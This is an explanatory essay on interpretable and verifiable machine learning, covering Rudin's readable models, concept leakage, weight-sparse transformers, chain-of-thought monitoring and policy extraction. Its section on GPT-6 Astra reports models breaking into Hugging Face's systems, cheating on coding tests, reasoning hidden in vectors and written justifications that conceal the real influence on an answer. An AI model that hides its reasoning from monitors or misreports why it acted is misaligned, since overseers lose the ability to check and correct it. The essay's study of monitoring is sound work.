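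A monotonicity constraint can also allow unfair treatment. Suppose a lender scores applicants by income in thousands and subtracts 30 from anyone who lives in a certain district. The score is monotone in income, but an applicant from the district who earns 60,000 scores 30, while one from elsewhere who earns 40,000 scores 40. Nolte's group applied their method to records behind COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending that journalists had reported to be racially biased. Their network was monotone in four of the 13 inputs, but this does not show whether it treats racial groups alike.

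A Lipschitz bound wouldn't solve the problem either. It can guarantee that a small error in the recorded income won't change a decision, but that guarantee applies equally to wrong decisions. The lender could further restrict the network by removing the district from its inputs, but someone would first have to notice the problem, and an applicant's other details might still reveal where they live.

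## Whether readable models can match black-box accuracy

An inherently interpretable model shows people, by its own form, how it reaches each output. For example, if a lender's formula subtracts 30 points for living in a certain district, anyone who can read the formula would notice. People can't see how a black-box model reaches its outputs, either because it is too large or tangled or because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people who make high-stakes decisions can usually have an interpretable model without losing accuracy. If she is right, requiring readable models would sacrifice about as little as banning recursion in a control program.

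### Reading a model, explaining it and verifying it

Many organisations keep the black box and explain it afterwards, usually with a second, simpler model that imitates its outputs. An interpretable model doesn't need this second model, because people can read the model that makes the decision.

Readability also differs from ease of verification. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether income is above 30,000, and each path through them ends in a leaf that holds one answer. Suppose a tree has 10,000 leaves and a lender wants to prove that it never refuses anyone who earns over 100,000. A program can skip the leaves that no such applicant can reach and check the answers in the rest. This method is sound and complete, and it takes a fraction of a second. A person who spent ten seconds on each leaf would need about 28 hours and would hardly understand the tree as a whole by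 the end. A program can also be easy to read but very hard to verify, like the short one about Fermat's Last Theorem.

Readability depends on the subject and the reader, so Rudin doesn't offer a single definition. For tables of data, she often uses sparsity, meaning the model has few parts, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

### Rule lists, scoring tables and additive models

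A rule list is a chain of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides the case. Rudin gives one that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years:

- If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
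- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS produced this list from data. It looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ · number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least 1% of the cases to be worth adding. There are too many possible lists to try them all. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) describes how CORELS instead searches by branch and bound, as network verifiers do. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 33% of cases, for a total of 0.36. If another list begins with two rules that already misclassify 35% of all cases, its total will be at least 0.37 whatever rules follow, so CORELS can drop every list with that beginning. The search ends with a proof that no list has a lower total. The search for the list above took less than a minute.

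A scoring system adds up a few whole-number points. This one, also from Rudin's paper, predicts arrest within three years of release:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Prior arrests above a second, higher limit | 1 |
| Prior arrest under a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
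|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 20-year-old with no prior arrests scores 1, which means a predicted risk of 50.0%. At 30, the same person would score 0 (26.9%), and at 40, −1 (11.9%). The table is small enough to prove some of its properties by hand. Nobody aged 40 or over can score more than 3 − 1 = 2, so their predicted risk never exceeds 73.1%. Finding good whole-number points is much harder than using them. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months working on a scoring system by hand before RiskSLIM, the algorithm behind this table, helped him.

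A generalized additive model draws a separate curve for each input and adds up their heights:

score = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

People can read a generalized additive model one curve at a time. The GA2M variant adds terms for pairs of inputs, which one can draw as heat maps. For a yes-or-no outcome, the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). If the score consists only of a constant of −2.2, the probability is 10%, and a curve that adds 1 point raises it to about 23%.

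### Rudin's argument

Rudin's case against black boxes in high-stakes decisions rests on three premises:

1. Explanations of a black box can misrepresent what it computes.
2. On structured data with meaningful features, simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones.
3. Where many different models are nearly equally accurate, at least one of them is probably simple enough to read.

She concludes that nobody should accept a black box for such a decision without a serious attempt at an interpretable model.

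An explanation that matched the black box everywhere could replace it, so a separate explanation has to be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box for 90% of people, it is wrong for one person in ten. It can also match the black box's outputs while using different variables. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the data. A second model could imitate its outputs fairly well by using race. If the second model were used as the explanation, a defendant would be told that the prediction depended on race, although the first model never used it. Rudin thinks the journalists who accused COMPAS, the commercial reoffending tool, of racial bias made this mistake.

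This is a good reason to distrust explanations but a weaker reason to reject black boxes, because we can learn about black boxes in other ways. Nobody can read the ACAS Xu networks, but the proofs about them hold for the networks themselves. An imperfect explanation can also expose a fault. Rudin mentions a network that used the word "portable" on X-ray images as a clue, and grants that even an explanation after the fact would have revealed this.

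The argument about equally accurate models depends on the Rashomon set, which *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines as all the models whose error on the training data is below a chosen limit. Noise makes this set larger, as *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) explains. Suppose police rearrest 60% of a group, and nothing in the data distinguishes these people from the other 40%. No model can be expected to predict rearrest among new members of the group with more than 60% accuracy, and a single rule does as well there as a huge network.

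*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves, under certain assumptions, that if the Rashomon set (the set of models that perform about equally well on the data) is large, it contains a simple model. Roughly, the assumptions require simple models to be spread so densely among complex ones that any large enough region of good models includes one. That is plausible for rules about age and prior arrests but not for short rules about pixels. In practice, if several very different kinds of model perform about equally well when trained on the same data, the Rashomon set is probably large. This test doesn't produce a simple model, though, and finding one can be hard.

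### Re-arrest, pneumonia and loan defaults

The rule list above comes from data on Broward County, Florida, where COMPAS had scored 7,214 defendants, according to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. CORELS rule lists predicted re-arrest correctly in 66.5% of cases and COMPAS in 66.0%. Rudin helped develop CORELS, but others found similar results. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) reports that a linear formula using only age and number of prior convictions nearly matched COMPAS, which has 137 inputs. IEEE Spectrum's *Court Software No Better Than Mechanical Turk at Predicting Repeat Crime* reports that untrained people recruited online were right 67% of the time and COMPAS 65.2%.

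COMPAS is a weak test of whether readable models can match black boxes, however, because experts designed it without machine learning, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. Dressel and Farid's comparison with more complicated algorithms is a better test, and none of those algorithms beat the formula with two inputs. In Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018), Farid suggests that the data may contain no further signal. The Rashomon argument should work when data is limited in this way, but the same limit means that the best readable model is wrong about one defendant in three.

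Short models have the practical advantage of fewer data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has at least one error 73% of the time, compared with about 3% for a form with three entries.

The pneumonia case is stronger evidence for readability. In the mid-1990s, a research project trained models to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random survivor.) But a program that learned readable rules from the data had produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. Sending asthmatics home because of this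 pattern could have killed them. The researchers knew how to correct the networks for asthma, but not what else the networks had learned, so they used logistic regression instead.

About twenty years later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), trained a GA2M on 9,847 of these patients and tested it on another 4,352. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees (a sum of many small decision trees) and 0.846 for a random forest (an average of many trees). The asthma pattern appeared again, now as one curve that a doctor could delete or redraw. The curves for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps for the same reason, and the earlier project had missed both. Deleting the asthma curve may not remove the whole effect, since wheezing and lung disease often accompany asthma and have their own curves.

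Caruana's group then used the method to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Its AUC was 0.7833, almost the same as the 0.7835 for boosted trees. But the model had 4,456 terms, and the paper shows only the six largest contributions to risk for each of three patients. These let a doctor follow the main reasons for one prediction, but nobody is going to check thousands of curves, and any of them could contain a misleading pattern like the one for asthma.

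In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest to explain black-box models that predict loan defaults, using data on about 10,000 applications and 23 inputs. Rudin and her colleagues entered an additive model instead of explaining a black box, and won a FICO recognition award. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the model, which sorts the inputs into ten groups, such as past delinquency, computes a risk for each group, and combines the ten risks. The model is monotone where lenders require it. The table shows accuracy with the original inputs and after the researchers divided each input into ranges.

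| Model | Original inputs | Inputs cut into ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | – | 73.8% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Neural network, two layers | 68.4% | 73.1% |

The ranges mattered more than the choice of model, which supports Rudin's view that careful data preparation removes most of the accuracy gap. But the additive model's designers also ran the rival models, and may not have tuned them well. Boosted trees choose their own ranges, so one might expect a well-tuned XGBoost to score above 70.9% on the original inputs.

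### Hundreds of tables at once

Additive models do less well in larger comparisons, but still perform respectably. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested an additive model with pairwise interactions on the 300 datasets of TALENT, a benchmark for tabular data. The model ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting numbers and 7th of 32 at predicting categories. The paper also summarises a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues on 20 datasets, where additive models were competitive with five kinds of black box.

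The TALENT model is harder to read than Caruana's pneumonia model, however, because it includes every pair of inputs. For the 23 FICO inputs, that would mean 253 heat maps, whereas the pneumonia model used only 10 of its 1,035 possible pairs. The TALENT model did less well when Dimitriadis and colleagues left the pairs out, so the version that competes with the black boxes is rather hard to read.

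The additive form seems to help where training data are missing. Dimitriadis and colleagues cut regions out of the middle of 22 datasets, trained models on the rest, and tested them on the removed data. On average, R², the share of variation that a model explains, fell by 0.25 less for the additive model than for LightGBM, a leading version of boosted trees. Two datasets account for more than half of that average, but the median difference was 0.12, and the additive model's R² fell less on 18 of the 22.

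Boosted trees may no longer be the most accurate black-box models for tabular data. Tabular foundation models are pretrained neural networks that take a new table's labelled rows as input and predict the missing labels without further training. *TabTune* (2025) reports mean accuracies of about 85–88% for them and 83–86% for boosted trees. If additive models only match boosted trees, they may now be 2 to 4 percentage points behind the best black boxes, although this estimate combines results from different datasets. Pretraining can also help produce readable models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a pretrained network that produces all the curves of an additive model in a single pass. The predictions come from these curves, which people can read even though they can't read the network.

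*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when an outcome depends mostly on combinations of many inputs. Suppose a lamp lights when an odd number of three switches are on, and each switch is equally likely to be on or off. No single switch or pair of switches gives any information about the lamp, so ordinary training leaves a GA2M predicting 50% in every case. A decision tree with eight leaves predicts the lamp perfectly and is easy to read, so a poor result for one kind of readable model doesn't rule out another. With thirty switches, however, the tree would need about a billion leaves, too many to read.

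### Images, prototypes and leaking concepts

A sparse model of an image makes little sense, because a few pixels can't show what the image contains. Designers therefore leave most of the network unreadable and constrain its last steps.

Prototype networks classify an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. To identify a sparrow, the network might match the bird's head, throat and feathers to stored examples and add up the weighted similarities. This sum determines the label, so the comparisons are part of the classification, not an explanation added afterward. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black-box networks they are based on. But ordinary deep layers compute the similarities, so a person can see which two patches the network matched but not why the two scored as similar.

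A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, such as "young" or "has a beak", and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. If a concept is wrong, a person can correct it and see whether the label changes. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes how this kind of correction can fail when concept values carry more information than their names suggest, which is called leakage. For example, a network could output 0.91 for young men and 0.92 for young women. Both values indicate "young" with high confidence, but the last step can use the difference to tell men from women. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a network classified a person as male by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

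Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't lower accuracy. One test is to keep only the concepts that should be irrelevant to the label. If the model still predicts well, the concepts are leaking. Rounding each concept to yes or no reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

Concept embedding models are meant to ease the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that they may be less interpretable than standard concept bottleneck models. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage, or how much more information the predicted concepts carry about the label than the true concepts do. The standard model scored 0.052 and the embedding model 0.098, in a single training run of each. A design called ECBM scored 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score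 therefore means little unless the predicted label depends on the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats bypassing the concepts in this way as a direct route for leakage.

Text poses similar difficulties, and designers of interpretable language models have tried other constraints.

### Whether people use readable models better

A readable model helps only if people use what they read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear formula that had either two or eight inputs and whose coefficients were either shown or hidden. Every group saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

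People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing its predictions. They did not follow those predictions more closely than people who had the eight-input black box, although doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. The last two apartments in the first experiment had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who saw the model's coefficients were less likely to correct these errors than people who didn't.

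The researchers suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the unusual apartments. When they added a note about the odd combination of rooms, the difference nearly disappeared. People who made their own estimate before seeing the model also did better. The presentation may therefore matter as much as the model, and showing eight coefficients at once seems to have worked particularly badly.

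These results are compatible with the pneumonia case. The participants were laypeople judging one apartment at a time, and the formula was reasonable but failed on unusual inputs. Caruana's group looked for faults in the model before anyone used it on patients, and had medical knowledge to check it against. An expert auditing a model may gain much more from readability than a judge who sees its score for one defendant. This is a guess, because the apartment experiments didn't test experts or audits.

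### Where the claim holds

Rudin's claim applies to tables with up to a few dozen meaningful inputs and a noisy outcome, such as re-arrest or loan default. On such data, a readable model will probably come within a point or two of the best black box's accuracy. With thousands of inputs, an additive model can stay accurate, but people can read only small parts of it. For images, the evidence supports models whose last steps are readable but whose earlier layers are not.

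It is hard to predict how much accuracy a readable model will lose on a new tabular dataset. Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods as well. She also considers a stricter rule that would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Without such a rule, a company that charges for each prediction has little reason to look for a model simple enough for its customers to write down and use themselves.

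## Language models built to be inspected

Nobody can yet verify a large language model the way Katz's group verified the ACAS Xu networks, because such models are far too large for today's verifiers and there is no table of correct outputs to compare them with. Developers can still restrict a language model so that people can inspect it, either by making its internal computation easier to follow or by keeping it dependent on reasoning it writes out in words.

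A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. In a transformer, each token starts as a list of numbers, and each layer in a stack adds to those numbers. The places in the list are called channels. Some layers contain neurons, which read channels and write back to them. Others contain attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones.

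### Forcing most weights to zero

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly every neuron connects to every channel. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and a single concept may be spread over many neurons, so examining neurons one at a time reveals little. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent this by training transformers in which most weights are zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025).

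After each step, the training procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The fraction kept falls over the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron in a model with 2,048 channels then takes input from only a handful of them, which makes it hard to spread a concept across many channels.

The group trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. To find the part of the model responsible, they gave every node (a neuron, or a point where a layer reads or writes a channel) an on-off switch. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training data. A search then looks for the switch settings with the lowest value of

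task error + λ · number of nodes left on,

much as CORELS does for rule lists, but without a proof that no smaller solution exists. The remaining nodes and the weights between them form the circuit for the task.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron turns on for an opening mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. The model predicts a double mark if this value is positive and a single one if it is negative.

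On average across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code about equally well. The circuits could do the tasks with everything else frozen, and freezing the circuits instead sharply reduced performance.

The researchers also predicted an error by reading one circuit. The model had to determine whether a list it was closing was inside another list. Its circuit detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over all the tokens so far, and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. If each opening bracket counts as 1, two in 10 tokens average 0.2, but two in 100 tokens average 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 for a single bracket in 10 tokens. The researchers therefore expected the model to mistake long nested lists for flat ones, an error that tests on short lists would have missed. The model did make this error, as did dense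 models of similar ability.

The main drawback is that weight-sparse models need far more computation. Gao and colleagues estimate 100 to 1,000 times as much as an equally capable dense model, both in training and in use. This is partly because graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and a block that is almost all zeros takes as long as a full one. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for block multiplication can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for everything else. Better software could narrow the gap, but the group thinks weight-sparse models can never run as efficiently as dense ones. JPL expected its ban on recursion to have no measurable drawback in new code, whereas a company that accepted even a hundredfold increase in computation would soon fall behind its competitors.

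Analyzing these circuits also provides weaker guarantees than a verifier does. Freezing the other nodes at their averages shows that the circuit is sufficient when those nodes behave normally, but an unusual text might drive one of them to a value that changes the answer. The circuits do not fully pass a stricter test, causal scrubbing, which replaces the supposedly irrelevant values with ones that the same nodes take on other texts. The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They have not yet managed to scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping them readable.

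*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and tries to explain single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have an understandable role on their own, far more than in dense models.

### Passing the computation through named concepts

The company Guide Labs restricts only the last part of the computation. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a language model with 8 billion parameters that can trace each token it generates to concepts that people have names for. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it works. An ordinary transformer processes the text, and a concept layer then splits the score of each possible next token y into a sum:

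score(y) = contribution of concept 1 + contribution of concept 2 + … + remainder.

In an invented example, the text is "The striker scored a" and the model's score for "goal" is 4.5. The concept "football" contributes 3.0, "news report" 0.4 and the remainder 1.1. Removing "football" would lower the score by exactly 3.0, because the model computes the score by adding these numbers.

The concepts range from broad topics such as sport to narrow ones such as ranked-choice ballot counting. No suitable list existed, so the company extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and trained a program to label over a trillion tokens with them. Even a list this long is incomplete, and *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a strict concept bottleneck may discard information the task needs. The remainder in Steerling-8B keeps such information,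 but an inspector can see only the remainder's size.

By the company's own measurements, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concept layer, because the other models also trained for longer. Better evidence comes from smaller models that the company trained with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computation. The layer carried a small penalty that did not grow with scale. If other groups can confirm this, and it holds for much larger models, named concepts would carry a far smaller penalty than sparse weights.

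They involve smaller trade-offs partly because they restrict less of the model. A person can see that "football" added 3.0 to the score, but not how the transformer identified the text as being about football. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that the whole model is understandable. Concepts can also leak, as they do in image classifiers. If "sports" also carries information about gender, its label is incomplete, even though its contribution to the score is still exact.

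The position paper *From Found to Designed* (2026) argues that developers should treat concepts as deliberate parts of a language model's design and notes that research on this has only recently begun.

### Leaving the model alone and analysing it afterwards

Many researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what networks compute, accept the model as it is and try to improve the analysis. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a trained model's internal values as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers have found features for the Golden Gate Bridge and for behaviours relevant to safety. This approach doesn't reduce the model's capability, and it applies to the models people actually use.

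The resulting explanations are harder to read and to trust. According to Gao and colleagues, one group's circuits had thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections. Another group traced circuits in commercial models but could not fully explain why attention heads copy from some tokens and not others, and had to analyse each prompt separately to get clean results.

Madsen and colleagues cite a more worrying result from 2026, in which Korznikov and colleagues found that randomised autoencoders did as well as fully trained ones on two standard tests, one for finding concepts and one for editing the model's behaviour. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that the model computes with the features a trained autoencoder finds, though the result doesn't show that those features are imaginary. Madsen and colleagues have a reason to stress such results because they are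 promoting an alternative.

Restricted models may also help researchers analyze unrestricted ones. Gao's group trained a sparse model together with a dense one and added simple maps, called bridges, that translate between the two at each layer. They changed the channel in the sparse model that records the kind of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to predict a single mark where a double one was correct. The effect was weaker in a second experiment, and both models had only four layers.

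### Reasoning that has to pass through words

A transformer's layers run in a fixed order, once for each new token. Information can move up through the layers and from earlier tokens to later ones, but it can return from the top layer to the bottom only through the token the model has just written. Suppose a model has 10 layers that can each perform one step of a calculation, and a problem needs 30 steps that each depend on the one before. The model has to run at least three times, and the text it writes in between has to carry the intermediate results.

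Developers train reasoning models to write a long text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another model can read this text and look for signs of misbehaviour. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier work showing that written reasoning becomes a necessary part of the computation when a task is hard enough. The paper proposes measuring legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer).

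The argument has two gaps. It doesn't apply to problems that the model can solve within its 10 steps, and it shows only that information passes through the tokens, not that the tokens have their ordinary meaning.

Looped transformers, also described as having recurrent depth, provide another way back to the lower layers. They feed the output of a block of layers into the same block several times before writing anything. If the 10 layers in the example run three times for each token, the model can perform all 30 steps without writing a word. The intermediate results are hidden vectors, long lists of numbers that nobody can read as text. Looping is attractive because it can save computation. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reports that looped transformers have matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computation.

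Loops are not the only issue, because an ordinary transformer with 30 layers could also do the 30 steps without writing them down. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, questions whether loops have anything to do with hidden reasoning. The example depends on how many steps fit between one written token and the next. If the number of loops has a fixed limit, a tool can calculate the most layers that a token can pass through, much as it calculates stack depth for a program without recursion. A rule that limited this number would be easy to check, but it would not limit how much a model learns to do in each layer, and nobody knows what number would be low enough.

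### The 2025 appeal and GPT-6 Astra

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several institutes and universities urged developers to preserve readable reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) called such reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety, which changes in training or a move to reasoning in hidden vectors could remove. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was a co-author.

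A year later, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Kahn reports that part of its architecture is looped. Pachocki replied to critics that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about the precedent it set, because other companies might go further. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, another author of the 2025 appeal, called for an industry standard with careful technical specifications.

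OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how well a second model, the monitor, could identify what Astra had done. In some tests, the monitor had to detect whether a hint the researchers had added to a question influenced the answer, and in others, whether Astra had cheated on a coding task. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent ones it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

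Monitors that could read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. But Astra's reasoning was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less of it, and the difference was smaller when Astra wrote more. Astra could also do far more than earlier models with written reasoning switched off. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. So the first gap in the argument is widening, because models can do more tasks without writing down their reasoning.

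Astra also has more control over what its reasoning text contains. OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture don't explain this, but that statement doesn't cover how much reasoning the model can do without writing it out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence of Astra hiding the reasoning for a task inside ordinary, unrelated text. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critical review, calls OpenAI's claim that Astra can't do this unjustified. Failing to find such hidden reasoning is weaker evidence than showing that it can't exist.

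### Good reasons that are not the real ones

A chain of thought can be clear and sensible and seem complete, yet leave out what produced the answer. Suppose a model recommends a treatment in 40% of runs, but in 70% when the question mentions that the patient favours it. Every chain of thought may give sound medical reasons and never mention the patient's opinion. Nobody could identify the false ones by reading them, because the influence only becomes visible when someone compares the two sets of runs.

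OpenAI found this pattern in Astra, in health questions that included a patient's opinion and in tests of destructive actions. The added information shifted the answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Unlike most of the decline, this pattern remained when Astra wrote at greater length. In the health questions, Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. The argument about layers doesn't help here, because leaning towards someone's opinion takes little computation and can easily happen without being written down.

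An inspector could run more checks on a model like Steerling-8B. One is to hide the words about the patient's opinion and measure how far the score of the recommended treatment falls. The model can handle such gaps because it was trained to fill in hidden tokens. The inspector could also check how much a concept such as "patient preference" contributed, but if the opinion's influence had leaked into a concept labelled "medical evidence", the breakdown by concept would be as misleading as the written reasons. Researchers could try to trace the influence through the weights of a weight-sparse model, but Gao's group trained its models only on Python code.

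OpenAI says Astra's results show the need for methods that don't rely on the chain of thought. One option it is investigating is monitoring the model's internal activations, which requires knowing what the activations mean.

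## Turning a trained policy into a program or decision tree

A controller such as ACAS Xu follows a policy, a rule that maps the state it observes to the action it takes. Developers often train policies by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions, usually in a simulator, and training makes the actions that lead to high rewards more likely. The network needs no restrictions during training, because developers can then copy its behaviour into a decision tree or a short program, check the copy, and install only the copy. Software teams do something similar when they prototype an idea in whatever language is quickest and then rewrite it in a restricted language for the product.

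A programmer who rewrites a prototype can read the original code, but nobody can read the trained network, so an algorithm has to learn the program or decision tree from examples of what the network does.

### How VIPER copies a network

The obvious method is to record the network at work and fit a tree to the recorded states and actions. This tends to fail because the tree makes small mistakes. A tree that drives a car might drift towards the edge of the road, where the network never went, and the recordings contain nothing about how to steer back. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, present an algorithm called VIPER that works in rounds instead:

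1. Run the current tree and record the states it reaches. (The first round runs the network.)
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from all the data, picking a state more often if a wrong action there would cost more.
4. Fit a new tree to this set and return to step 1.

At the end, VIPER keeps the best tree from any round. An earlier algorithm, DAGGER, already had the other steps, and VIPER adds the third. It relies on scores like those in the ACAS Xu table, where Q(s, a) is the total reward for taking action a in state s and following the network from then on. The weight of a state is

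w(s) = V(s) − the lowest Q(s, a) among all actions a,

where V(s) is the total reward for following the network from the start. Suppose the data contain 990 states in which the ball is flying away from the paddle, and the best and worst actions score 10 and 9.9. In another 10 states, the ball is about to pass the paddle, and the scores are 10 and 0. The first group has a total weight of 990 × 0.1 = 99 and the second 10 × 10 = 100. The 10 critical states therefore make up about half of the new training set, although they are only 1% of the data.

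Bastani and colleagues use an example to show why simple agreement with the network is a poor goal for a copy. A corridor has a large reward down a side turning and a slightly smaller one at the right-hand end. The network's policy is to go left and take the turning. A copy that always goes left agrees with the network everywhere except at the turning but gets no reward, while one that always goes right gets nearly the full reward despite disagreeing almost everywhere.

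### What VIPER's trees made provable

The table shows results for a video game, a simplified version of it, a cart that balances a pole, and a simulated running robot. Each node in the tree is either a question or a final answer.

| Task | Nodes | Reward, tree / network | Property checked | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 / 21 | How far a state can change before the action does | Under 3 s per state |
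| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 / 250 | The paddle never misses the ball | Under 5 s |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 | 200 / 200 | The pole stays up for ten steps | 1.5 s |
| Half-cheetah robot | 9,757 | 4,014 / 4,189 | None | – |

For Atari Pong, the weighting made the tree about ten times smaller than DAGGER's, which needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score. The group also ran Reluplex, the verifier used on ACAS Xu, on a neural network trained for the same game. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the five states they tried and returned no result within an hour on the fifth.

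Bastani and colleagues had no equations for how the Atari game moves, so they couldn't prove that the tree always wins. They therefore wrote their own Pong, with a wall in place of the opponent. They only had to prove that any ball starting in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies again. The tree had played perfectly in tests, but the solver found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The solver proved that the tree never loses once they either added one question at the top of the tree or made the paddle slightly longer.

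The original network did not make this mistake, so the copying had introduced it. The network might have made other mistakes, but nobody could check. A proof about the tree does not apply to the network, but that doesn't matter if only the tree is deployed. Likewise, a network's good record is no evidence that its copy is safe.

The cart-pole proof is limited because it covers only ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the cart's motion. The group also wanted to prove that a controller would bring the system to rest at its target, but neither the network nor the tree copied from it did so. They had to copy a conventional controller from control theory instead. This produced a three-node tree, with a linear formula at each leaf, that provably brings the system to rest at the target if it starts close enough.

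### Searching for a program

The copy can also be a short program. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for programs to drive a simulated racing car. They first wrote a sketch, a grammar that limits which programs the search may consider. The sketch allowed if-then choices between PID controllers, a standard type that computes an action from the current error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change in error. The search tries programs similar to the current one, tunes their numerical parameters to match the network's actions, runs the best program, and adds the states it reached to the data used for matching.

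One of the programs it found sets the acceleration to

3.97·e + 0.01·(sum of the last five values of e) + 48.79·(fall in engine speed since the last reading),

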